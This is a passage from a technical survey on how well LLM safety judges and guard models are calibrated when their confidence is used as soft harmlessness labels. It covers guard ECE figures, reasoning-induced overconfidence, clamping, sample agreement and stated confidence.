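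| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 26.1% | 22.2% (Solar) | 40.8% (Llama2) |
| HarmBench-Llama | 28.0% | 6.4% (Qwen) | 26.7% (Koala) |

Even the best average is above 10%, which Liu and colleagues describe as the usual mark of poor calibration. In most cases, the cause was overconfidence. On one of the prompt benchmarks, Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts a confidence between 90% and 100%. The researchers did not class the two Aegis guards or MD-Judge as overconfident.

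Suppose a guard gives every verdict a confidence of 0.95 and has an ECE of 0.24, so only 71% of its verdicts are right. Under a reward of 1 − p, each response it calls safe gets 0.95, but the correct reward is 0.71 if its "safe" verdicts are as accurate as the rest. The soft labels are also nearly hard ones, so they would mark few close calls for a developer who chose them for that purpose.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. HarmBench-Llama had an ECE of 15.1% on responses from HarmBench, the attack benchmark it was built for, and 52.5% on responses from WildGuardMix, a broader set. Its developers trained it to detect whether an attack had succeeded, so judging WildGuardMix responses was probably a somewhat different task.

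The differences between writers are more worrying for training, because a policy's responses change as it learns. The ten groups have only 33 to 69 responses each, so chance alone can produce an ECE of several points, but it can hardly explain the gap between 10.5% and 49.4% for Llama-Guard.

Liu and colleagues suggest that some guards were trained on a single model's responses and generalise badly to those of other models. That fits Llama-Guard, which was trained on responses from Llama models and had its lowest error on Llama2. The other results in the table fit less well, since HarmBench-Mistral and WildGuard were trained on responses from more diverse sources and their errors still varied by 27 and 28 percentage points. Seven of the nine guards had their lowest error on responses from Qwen, regardless of their training data, so some models' responses may be easier to judge.

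Pooling the writers' responses would have hidden much of this miscalibration. WildGuard's ECE was 13.1% on the whole attack set but averaged 19.8% over the ten groups. Part of the difference is small-sample noise, but overconfidence on one writer's responses can also cancel underconfidence on another's when they are pooled.

Some newer guards are better calibrated. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for a guard for images and text that outputs only a label, so training a model to give one-token verdicts doesn't always make it poorly calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard had the best average ECE, at 8.75%. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers in that comparison, but their confidence was less reliable.

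*Safety Reconstructed* also reports the share of all examples that a guard gets wrong with confidence above 90%. This is useful alongside ECE for soft labels because it captures the mistakes that put a label furthest from the correct answer.

### General-purpose models that err in one direction

Most developers who use AI feedback get it by prompting a general-purpose model rather than a guard. Hu's Safety-Flag compares six open general-purpose models with four guards on the same items. The items come from seven benchmarks, with 198 to 200 from each and about equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. Only BeaverTails has the models judge a response together with its prompt. The other benchmarks consist of user prompts, dialogue, statements about groups of people, or descriptions of actions.

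A false alarm is a harmless item that the model flags, and a miss is a harmful item that it doesn't flag. The last two columns give the calibration error separately for harmful and harmless items.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | ECE, harmful | ECE, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.172 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.073 | 0.264 |
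| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.322 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 |

All six models were overconfident. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its accuracy plus its ECE equals its average confidence. By this calculation, Gemma and both Qwen models had an average confidence of about 0.99, with accuracies between 0.80 and 0.86.

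Log loss makes the problem more obvious. Hu's six models scored between 0.73 and 2.44, all worse than the 0.69 a judge would get by always answering 0.5. The reason is a minority of extremely confident mistakes. Qwen2.5-32B was wrong on 13.6% of items and had a log loss of 1.53. If its correct verdicts added almost nothing to the total, the average mistake contributed about 11, which corresponds to giving the correct verdict a probability of 1 in 80,000. Although this model was the most accurate of the six, its raw probabilities would have made terrible soft labels.

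OLMo and Qwen2.5-32B had almost the same ECE, although OLMo missed six times as much harmful content. For example, given 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, OLMo would pass 54 of the harmful items and 90 of the harmless ones at its error rates, so 37.5% of the 144 items it called "safe" would be harmful. Of the 56 items it flagged, 46 (82%) would be harmful. If OLMo's confidence were 0.80 in every verdict, which is about its average, the flagged items would be almost perfectly calibrated, but the passed items would get a harm probability of 0.20 instead of 0.375. The resulting ECE would be 0.13, close to what Hu measured.

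OLMo's ECE is low because its confidence is fairly mild, which limits the penalty for being wrong. The errors are mostly of one kind, which matters a great deal for labels but isn't reflected in ECE. OLMo's labels would reward more than half of the harmful content as probably safe, while Llama's would penalise most harmless content. In a balanced set of 200 items, Llama flags 177, of which only 92 are harmful, so a flag from Llama is almost no evidence of harm.

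How often each kind of error occurs then depends on the proportion of harmful responses in the training data. If 5% of the responses are harmful and the error rates stay the same, Llama's verdict is wrong on 81% of all responses and OLMo's on 12%. OLMo makes far fewer errors overall, but it still passes 54% of the harmful responses, which the labels are meant to catch. Rescaling a judge's confidence can lower its ECE without changing any of these verdicts.

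OLMo also did much worse on BeaverTails, the only benchmark that contains responses, than its average suggests. It missed 94% of the harmful responses and flagged 7% of the harmless ones, so about half of the responses it passed were harmful, the same share as in the whole set. Its ECE was 0.446, which implies a confidence of around 0.94. Under a reward of 1 − p, a typical harmful response and a typical harmless one would both have received about 0.94. Llama had the worst ECE overall but the best on BeaverTails, at 0.218. With about 200 items, the small differences between models could be due to chance, but the gap between OLMo and the rest is too large for that. A developer who chose a judge by its average over the seven benchmarks could easily pick the wrong one for labelling responses.

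The guards were better calibrated on average, but some of them also had one-sided errors. Hu left out the benchmark on everyday moral judgments because guards aren't built for it. On the other six, the general-purpose models had an average ECE of 0.205, and the guards ranged from 0.076 for Aegis to 0.178 for ShieldGemma. Aegis and WildGuard had an advantage because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks of the same name. Without the overlapping cases, the guards averaged 0.13. ShieldGemma wrongly flagged only 4% of harmless items but missed 50% of harmful ones, largely because its policy covers just four types of harm. A label that is correct under that policy can therefore be wrong under the developer's.

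The results for Llama-Guard-3 show that we can learn little about a guard from a single calibration figure. Hu measured an ECE of 0.155, while Liu and colleagues measured 0.111 on WildGuardMix responses and 0.323 on BeaverTails responses. The ECE was 0.049 on the test set that Lee, Moon and colleagues used for Jev. The guard is nominally the same in all these measurements, but the items, labels and definition of harm differ.

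Little is known about how well calibrated the strongest current models are. Hu could read token probabilities from only one commercial model, gpt-4.1-mini, which had an ECE of 0.146 and missed 25% of harmful items. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

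## Judges that reason first, and agreement across repeated samples

The judges described so far gave their verdicts immediately. Many developers instead have the judge write out its reasoning first, because this often makes the verdict more accurate. Bai and colleagues found that this significantly improved their larger models' accuracy on the 438 comparison questions. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, was also less sensitive to irrelevant features, such as the order of the responses, when it reasoned first.

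Reasoning before judging gives only a small and inconsistent gain in accuracy on harm. Lee, Phatale and colleagues found that with a short prompt, reasoning raised PaLM 2's agreement with human harmlessness labels from 69.4% to 70.6%. With a detailed prompt it made no difference, and two solved examples without any reasoning gave higher agreement, at 72.1%. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested judges on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. On the safety pairs, reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 72.7% to 78.1% when it compared the two responses directly, but lowered it from 80.8% to 73.0% when it scored each response separately.

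Whatever reasoning does for accuracy, it usually makes the verdict token's probability much less useful as a soft label.

### Why the final token becomes nearly certain

Suppose a judge evaluates a response about opening a locked door. It generates reasoning that concludes the response is safe because the advice is general and available on any locksmith's website. The verdict is the next token, and "safe" gets a probability of 0.99 or more because "unsafe" would contradict the sentence just before it. On another run, the reasoning might have focused on burglary and concluded that the response was unsafe, and the judge would have given "unsafe" 0.99.

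Let x be the case and z the reasoning. The token probability after reasoning is P(unsafe | x, z), which is the judge's confidence given that particular text. The developer wants the judge's confidence given only the case, which is an average over all the chains of reasoning that the judge might have written:

P(unsafe | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(unsafe | x, z)

There are far too many possible chains to add up, but a developer can sample n of them and average the resulting probabilities:

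p̂ = (1/n) · [P(unsafe | x, z₁) + … + P(unsafe | x, z_n)]

The average across sampled chains is an unbiased estimate of the sum. If seven of ten chains end with a probability of 0.99 and three with 0.01, the estimate is 0.696. A developer who samples only one chain gets a label of 0.99 or 0.01 and misses the judge's uncertainty, which appears as variation between chains.

Wang and colleagues call this effect sharpening and measured it by the standard deviation of the judge's distribution over verdicts. For a choice between two responses, this is √(p(1−p)), where p is the probability of the preferred verdict. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's standard deviation averaged 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. If every pair had exactly the average value, p would be 0.996 without reasoning and 0.999996 with it. So GPT-4o was already very confident without reasoning. Its squared error in these comparisons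 was always lowest without reasoning.

### Measurements on safety labels

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tracked the probability of "unsafe" while the judge was still reasoning. After each token, they cut the reasoning off, supplied the opening of the verdict, and read the probability. For one harmless input, it began at 9% and ended at 99%.

They then averaged these trajectories over many false alarms and found that the probabilities rose steadily. Some rise was inevitable, since they had picked cases that ended in the wrong verdict. The size of the rise is more informative, because the probabilities approached certainty when anything above 0.5 would have been enough for a false alarm.

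The same researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. When the model reasoned first, most of its probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when its verdict was wrong. Without reasoning, it gave many more probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7.

Their main measure was recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, which is the share of unsafe texts the judge flagged when the threshold was high enough that it flagged at most 1% of safe texts. Averaged over nine test sets, the fine-tuned model's recall was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it, although reasoning improved its accuracy at the ordinary threshold of 0.5.

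This measure depends only on how the judge ranks the cases, so it doesn't measure calibration. It matters for soft labels because rescaling can't repair a bad ranking. If a judge gives 0.999 to hundreds of harmful responses and to dozens of harmless ones, no formula applied to 0.999 will separate them.

Five of the nine test sets consist of responses, which are what a harmlessness label describes. The table shows recall on those sets at a 1% false-alarm rate for QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason. The researchers switched off its reasoning by supplying an empty reasoning section.

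| Responses from | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 94.9% | 73.1% |
| WildGuard | 21.1% | 13.8% |
| BeaverTails | 20.0% | 7.7% |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 6.2% |
| SafeRLHF | 7.4% | 2.5% |

Reasoning lowered recall on all five sets. Recall was poor on four of them even without reasoning, so turning it off doesn't make QwQ-32B a good source of confident labels.

Chegini and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only when at least 90% certain. This raised its recall on ToxicChat, a set of user prompts, from 21.5% to 40.1%, but judging without reasoning generally remained better. In the other, they averaged the probabilities from a run with reasoning and a run without. The average matched or beat the better of the two runs on each dataset, but these datasets tested detection of fabricated answers, not harm.

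A result from Hu seems to show the opposite. Hu read the token probabilities of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason, after it had reasoned. Its ECE was 0.109, against 0.368 for the ordinary chat version, but its accuracy was also much higher, at 81.5% against 53.6%. If both models were overconfident in every bin, their average confidence was 0.92 and 0.90, so the reasoning model was no less confident, and its ECE was lower because it was right more often. The reasoning model is still clearly the better of these two judges for a developer, because a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh the damage to the probabilities.

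Reasoning can also make a judge worse at predicting how divided people are. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the share of raters who would give a text a certain label, such as hate speech. They compared ordinary chat models with models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with one checkable answer, such as mathematics. On texts where at least a third of the raters disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models came closer to the true share in only 18% of the comparisons. On a random sample of texts, they came closer in 62%, probably because raters mostly agree on such texts, so a prediction near 0% or 100% is usually right.

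Asking an ordinary chat model to reason had the opposite effect, bringing it closer to the true share in 70% of the comparisons on divisive texts. Training that rewards a single correct answer may therefore do more harm here than the reasoning itself. These models were also instructed to consider why raters might disagree, unlike a typical harm judge.

### Clamping in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues had to clamp the probabilities from a second version of their labelling step. In that version, they replaced the pretrained judge with a model trained to be a helpful assistant, because it wrote better reasoning, and asked it to think step by step before choosing (A) or (B). The reasoning usually stated outright which response was better, and they noted that proper soft labels would have required several chains of reasoning for each pair.

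They clamped the probabilities instead, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range. A range of 20% to 80% improved the results slightly, and a range of 40% to 60% improved them further. Without clamping, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. They judged these differences by the quality of the responses and reported no figures for them. Crowdworkers found the final policy trained with the narrower range slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on labels without reasoning.

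The narrower clamp is

p′ = min(0.6, max(0.4, p))

Labels of 0.65, 0.95 and 0.9999 all become 0.6. Since nearly all the labels were already close to 0 or 1, nearly all of them became 0.4 or 0.6. This amounts to using hard labels with label smoothing, a standard technique that pulls every hard label the same distance toward 0.5, in this case from 0 to 0.4 and from 1 to 0.6. The labels still show which response the judge preferred, but most no longer show how strongly.

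This judge was probably right more than 60% of the time, so the clamped labels were likely underconfident, but they still worked better than the unclamped ones. Clamping likely helps because it limits how far any one label can push the reward model, though it doesn't recover the judge's real uncertainty. The target for the reward gap is 0.4 at a label of 0.6 and 4.6 at a label of 0.99.

### Does averaging over chains help?

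Averaging over chains could recover some of that uncertainty, but the two early tests measured only accuracy, and their results conflict. Bai and colleagues sampled five chains for each test question and averaged the probabilities, which raised accuracy a little further. Lee, Phatale and colleagues found that averaging lowered accuracy when they labelled pairs of summaries.

Their result depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. At 0 the model always picks the likeliest one, and at 1 it follows its own probabilities. One chain at temperature 0 agreed with the human choice on 78.0% of pairs. Averages over 16 chains did worse, and the loss grew with the temperature:

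| Chains | Temperature | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

Results with four chains were within 0.4 percentage points of those with 16. If random variation between chains had caused the loss, 16 should have done better than four. The researchers suggest that a higher temperature produces worse reasoning. That fits this pattern, but they found no common flaw when they read the chains.

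This is a good reason to avoid high temperatures when only the verdict matters, but it's weak evidence against averaging, because the comparison changed both the temperature and the number of chains. A fair test would compare 16 chains with one chain at the same temperature.

The test also doesn't measure calibration, because the researchers rounded the labels, as they did for harmlessness. For example, a judge might give 0.99 to every preferred summary and be right 78% of the time, then give 0.75 after averaging and be right 72.8% of the time. Its agreement would fall by five points, but the gap between its confidence and its accuracy would shrink from 0.21 to 0.02, which could be a good trade for soft labels.

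### How many samples a label needs

A developer who can't read token probabilities can still sample n verdicts and use k/n as the label, where k is the number of "unsafe" verdicts. This is sample agreement, which papers often call self-consistency. When reasoning has pushed every token probability close to 0 or 1, counting verdicts gives almost the same result as averaging probabilities.

If the judge would answer "unsafe" in a share p of all possible runs, k/n has the same standard error, √(p(1−p)/n), as a vote share from n raters. At a true share of 0.8, it is

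- 0.18 with 5 samples
- 0.13 with 10 samples
- 0.07 with 30 samples
- 0.04 with 100 samples

Ten samples therefore give a rough estimate at best. If the true share is 0.8, the label is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 about 77% of the time, 0.6 or lower 12% of the time, and exactly 1 the remaining 11%. Even so, sampling ten chains of reasoning for each of the 182,831 comparisons in Constitutional AI would have required more than 1.8 million in total.

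A label of exactly 1 causes trouble because its logit is infinite, and so is the reward gap it asks for. The usual solution is to add a small constant a to both counts:

p̂ = (k + a) / (n + 2a)

Ten out of ten becomes 11/12, or 0.92 (logit 2.4), with a = 1, and 0.95 (logit 3.0) with a = ½. The samples don't show which value of a is better, because ten unanimous verdicts are compatible with a wide range of true shares. A judge that answers "unsafe" in only 74% of its runs still produces ten out of ten about 5% of the time. For 30 out of 30, the share that gives the same 5% chance is about 90%.

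This is a particular problem for pointwise labels because most responses should have a chance of harm close to 0. Thirty samples, like a bin of 100 responses, are too few to distinguish a share of 0.01 from one of 0.001. Sample agreement is most informative in the middle of the range, where a developer wants to know whether a case is a close call.

The sampling temperature also affects the count. Suppose a judge answers with a single token and gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9. At a temperature of 0.7, a common setting, it will answer "unsafe" about 96% of the time, and taking more samples won't correct the difference. If the token probability is available, there is little reason to sample such a judge, because one reading gives the exact value that the samples only estimate. Hu found that agreement over five samples was also worse than the token probability at identifying likely errors.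 Five verdicts can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which leaves three levels of confidence.

### Ten samples are not ten opinions

Suppose ten independent experts are each right 70% of the time, and all ten call a response unsafe. If harmful and harmless responses are equally common, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800 to 1. Ten agreeing samples from one judge are much weaker evidence, because they share the same training, prompt and gaps in knowledge. If the judge doesn't recognise a slang term for a drug, it will probably miss the reference in all ten samples.

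The expected squared error of the label shows what more samples can and can't fix. Let p̄ be the share of all possible runs in which the judge answers "unsafe", and p*, as before, the share of raters who would call the response harmful. Then

expected squared error = (p̄ − p*)² + p̄(1−p̄)/n

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. If 90% of raters would call a response harmful but the judge does so in 20% of its runs, the first term is 0.49. Going from 10 samples to 30 lowers the total from 0.506 to 0.495.

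Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, give a real example of judges that are consistent but can't all be right. They had GPT-4o-Mini answer 300 questions about automated decisions and regulated advice, such as financial advice, then translated the questions and answers into five more languages and asked six judges whether each answer was safe. As a judge, GPT-4o-Mini gave the same verdict on every answer in every language. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts matched across languages about 80% of the time, but it called most of the English answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. Most of the other judges were far more lenient.

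High agreement can also come from a judge that nearly always gives the same answer. Another judge in the study, Command-A, gave the same safety verdict across languages 98.7% of the time. But its Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 98.5% agreement, so this agreement is very little evidence of whether the judge can tell safe answers from unsafe ones.

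Varying the instructions exposes some uncertainty that repeated runs of one prompt would miss. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used three differently worded prompts with the same Llama-3.1-8B judge to classify how 2.5 million outputs handled a request. All three verdicts matched on 75% of outputs overall. The rate was highest for outputs labeled plain compliance, at 80%, and fell to 62% for refusals and 48% for answers that steered the user toward something safer. The paper notes that these figures measure consistency, not agreement with people.

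### Simulating different annotators

Another approach varies the solved examples in the prompt, so that each run imitates a different person. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, call this method simulated annotators. They take N human annotators and put K of each one's past choices into a separate prompt. The judge then answers the new question once per prompt, without reasoning, and the developer averages the probabilities:

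p̂(A) = (1/N) · Σ_j P(A | x, examples from annotator j)

The confidence is the larger of p̂(A) and p̂(B). With five annotators and five examples each, the method needs only five short runs per comparison.

It greatly reduced overconfidence both on comparisons of chat responses and on comparisons of summaries. On the chat responses, ECE fell from 0.217 to 0.095 for GPT-4-turbo and from 0.374 to 0.075 for the much weaker Mistral-7B. Jung and colleagues also tried sampling several chains of reasoning and measuring how much their meanings varied, but this took more computation and did about as well as the plain token probability.

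Most of the method's benefit comes from putting varied examples in the prompt and averaging, and only a small part comes from imitating real people's tastes, despite the method's name. In a control experiment where the researchers gave the examples random labels, GPT-4-turbo's ECE on the chat responses still fell to 0.113, which is 85% of the full improvement. On the summaries, random labels achieved about 75% of the full improvement. This helps developers who have only one label per example. Majority labels also did nearly as well as individual annotators' choices.

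The resulting confidence tracks human disagreement to some extent. In a test on chatbot conversations, the judges abstained when their confidence was low. On average, 82% of human annotators sided with the majority on the comparisons where the judges abstained, compared with 90% on the others.

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on another 500 chat comparisons and found that higher confidence did not always mean higher agreement with people. The paper instead trains a small network to predict agreement from the judge's probabilities under every subset of the examples. With five annotators and five examples each, this takes 155 prompts per comparison.

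Both studies tested judgments of general quality, where raters typically disagree about style or completeness. Disagreements about harm may be harder to imitate with five examples, because they can depend on a rater's experience or interpretation of a policy. A developer could test this on DICES, which records each rater's verdicts separately, by building the prompts from some raters' verdicts and comparing the averaged probability with the other raters' verdicts.

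## Stated confidence, and how the signals compare

A developer can also ask the judge to state its confidence as a number next to its verdict, then turn that number into the label. This takes a single run and works with any model that follows instructions, even if its API doesn't return token probabilities.

The drawback of stated confidence is that the model writes "90%" after the verdict, as it would write any other phrase, whereas the token probability is part of the calculation that produces the verdict. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) warns that the stated number may reflect training patterns, the wording of the prompt or the fluency of the preceding reasoning.

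### Asking for the number

Hu asked the judge for a letter and a confidence from 1 to 10. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had judges name the better response and give a confidence from 0 to 100 and an explanation. Li, Li and colleagues asked only for the probability that response B is better. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked only for the probability that an answer is correct.

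If the judge states its confidence in a verdict, the developer has to convert that confidence into a probability of harm, so "safe" with 90% confidence becomes 0.1. The conversion goes wrong at the low end of the confidence scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) described that end to their models as "no confidence". A judge with no confidence in a two-way verdict is guessing, so the label should be 0.5. But the conversion turns "safe" with 10% confidence into 0.9, which contradicts the verdict. Asking the judge directly for the probability of harm avoids this problem.

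It also matters when the model states its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a number stated before any reasoning, which estimates the chance that the model will get the question right, from one stated after the answer, which estimates the chance that this particular answer is right. Only the second can go directly into a label, because the first is stated before there is a verdict. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence stated after answering was better calibrated in nearly all settings, but usually only modestly. The largest improvements were in mathematics, where working out the answer reveals more about the question's difficulty.

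The order of the fields has a similar effect. In the prompt from Tian, Han and colleagues, the explanation comes after the confidence, so it can only justify a number the judge has already given. A developer who wants the judge's reasoning to affect its confidence has to ask for the reasoning first.

### A few round numbers

Dai and Wang asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer exam questions, arithmetic problems and questions about common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of exactly 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and it was right on 85% of those questions.

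If a judge were similarly overconfident about pairs of responses, a label of 0.95 would train the reward model toward a reward gap of 2.9, when the judge's actual accuracy of 85% justifies a gap of 1.7. A label of 1 would train it toward an infinite gap, when an accuracy of 79% justifies 1.3.

The clustering seems to come at least partly from a tendency to give particular numbers. When Dai and Wang used irregular scales, such as 0 to 73, the models still tended to give round values. When they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the answers stayed near the top instead of spreading out. An answer of 95 rescales to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 100 but to 35/40, or 0.88, on a scale from 60 to 100, so a judge that writes 95 out of habit produces a different label on each scale.

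Dai and Wang found that a confidence scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better than one from 0 to 100. They scored how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with 1 being the best score possible given the model's accuracy on the task. The 0 to 20 scale raised GPT-5.2's score from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama-4-Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and did worst. Even the 0 to 20 scale moves in steps of 5 percentage points, so it can't express a 1% chance of harm.

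With access to token probabilities, a developer can recover some of the missing detail. The judge states its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages over all ten digits instead of taking the one the model wrote:

c = 0.05·P(0) + 0.15·P(1) + … + 0.95·P(9)

Suppose the judge gives probability 0.6 to the digit 9, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 5. The written answer alone would give 0.95, but weighting all three digits by their probabilities gives 0.88. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, tried a similar weighting because Qwen3-32B had stated only eight different confidence values on a set of film-review sentences, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. The weighting ranked errors better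 than any other method they tested and needed no extra runs.

### The signals on the same items

Two papers report results on stated confidence that seem to conflict. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the confidence stated by preference-trained models such as ChatGPT was usually better calibrated than their conditional probabilities, often with half the ECE. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found that models were highly overconfident when they stated their confidence, mostly giving multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%.

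Xiong and colleagues also found that methods with access to the model's internals did better, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The two results are compatible because ECE measures how closely confidence matches accuracy, while AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked by confidence.

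Hu found the same split on safety items. The table compares the signals for the six general-purpose models. AURC, which measures ranking, averages the error rates among the most confident 1% of verdicts, the most confident 2%, and so on up to all of them. Lower is better for both measures.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, token | AURC, stated | AURC, token | AURC, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
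| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.067 | 0.048 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.105 | 0.168 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.163 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.086 | 0.195 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.190 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.166 | 0.197 | 0.152 | 0.137 | 0.232 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.040 | 0.127 | 0.305 | 0.246 | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.189 | 0.368 | 0.329 | 0.300 | 0.427 |

For all six models, stated confidence had the lower ECE and token probability had the better ranking. The lower ECE is probably because stated confidence values were less extreme. Qwen2.5-7B was right on about 80% of items, while its token confidence averaged about 0.99. Its stated confidence averaged about 0.88, assuming the model was also overconfident at every level of stated confidence.

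OLMo has the lowest ECE in the table (0.040), but its stated confidence is nearly useless for finding errors. It was wrong on 32% of items, so a random ordering would give an AURC of about 0.32, while ordering by stated confidence gives 0.305. Its ECE is low mostly because its average stated confidence is close to its accuracy of 0.68. The two can't differ by more than the ECE, so the average must have been between 0.64 and 0.72.

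Li, Li and colleagues compared the signals on pairs of responses to general instructions. The table gives ECE and the share of pairs on which the judge agreed with the majority preference.

| Signal | Gemma-2-9B: ECE | Agreement | Qwen-2.5-7B: ECE | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, no reasoning | 0.118 | 77.7% | 0.185 | 67.2% |
| Stated after reasoning | 0.087 | 78.9% | 0.169 | 72.4% |
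| Agreement over 30 samples | 0.137 | 79.2% | 0.208 | 72.5% |
| Token probability | 0.129 | 80.7% | 0.210 | 73.8% |

Confidence stated after reasoning had the lowest ECE for both models. It also came closest to the split of votes, with a mean squared error of 0.107 for Gemma, compared with 0.116 for token probability. So reasoning improved stated confidence here, although it tends to push the verdict token's probability toward 0 or 1. But token probability gave the most accurate verdicts.

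Li, Li and colleagues simulated the votes by having Gemini-2.5-Flash judge each pair ten times, under randomly chosen personas. The results therefore show which signal best matches simulated votes on general quality, and the signals could rank differently when real people disagree about harm.

Larger judges mostly follow the same pattern on calibration. Tian, Han and colleagues measured all three signals for eight models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one response is correct and the other is subtly wrong. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE for six of the models. GPT-4o's was 0.39, against 0.45 for token probability and 0.47 for agreement over ten samples. An ECE of 0.39 is still very poor, since GPT-4o was right on only half of the pairs and its stated confidence averaged nearly 90%. DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate of the eight, was an exception, with an ECE of 0.12 for stated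 confidence and 0.07 for each of the other two signals.

### Why a soft label needs both calibration and ranking

Suppose three judges each give verdicts on 200 pairs. On the 100 easier pairs, 80% of their verdicts are right, and on the 100 harder pairs 60% are. The judges differ only in their confidence:

| Judge | Confidence on easier pairs | Confidence on harder pairs | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
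| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.245 | 0.62 |
| Flat | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Reversed | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.245 | 0.38 |

The right labels are 0.8 for the easier pairs and 0.6 for the harder ones. Rescaling can correct the overconfident judge's labels, but not those of the flat judge, which gives every pair the same number.

The reversed judge has the same ECE as the overconfident one, but the usual corrections can't repair it. They are monotone, so a higher confidence never comes out below a lower one. The best they can do here is replace both confidence values with 0.7. Afrin and Shihab prove that any strictly increasing correction leaves AUROC unchanged.

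A soft label needs good calibration so that the reward gap is the right size, and good ranking so that the large gaps go to the right pairs. If a developer has to choose, good ranking is the better starting point, because a modest set of labelled examples can correct the calibration. When Hu softened the token probabilities using a single fitted number per model, the ECE of those probabilities fell below that of stated confidence for five of the six models. The exception was OLMo, where the ECE was 0.048 for token probabilities and 0.040 for stated confidence. In the comparison by Li, Li and colleagues, the same kind of correction lowered Gemma's token ECE from 0.129 to 0.083, slightly below the 0.087 for confidence stated after reasoning.

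When there are no labelled examples or token probabilities, confidence stated after reasoning is probably the best single-run option. But a judge like OLMo, which states a confidence of about 0.7 in everything, would give pointwise labels of about 0.7 to whatever it flags and 0.3 to whatever it passes. Those are smoothed hard labels, much like the clamped ones in Constitutional AI, and they don't identify close calls.

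Token probability doesn't always rank errors well either. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) studied judges that check a response step by step and return a structured verdict. The verdict token's probability saturated above 0.999, and on Qwen3.5 judges of 4 to 27 billion parameters its AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.49, so the judges tended to be more confident when wrong. A developer should check how well the probability ranks errors on a labelled sample before fitting any correction.

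### Small changes in the measurement

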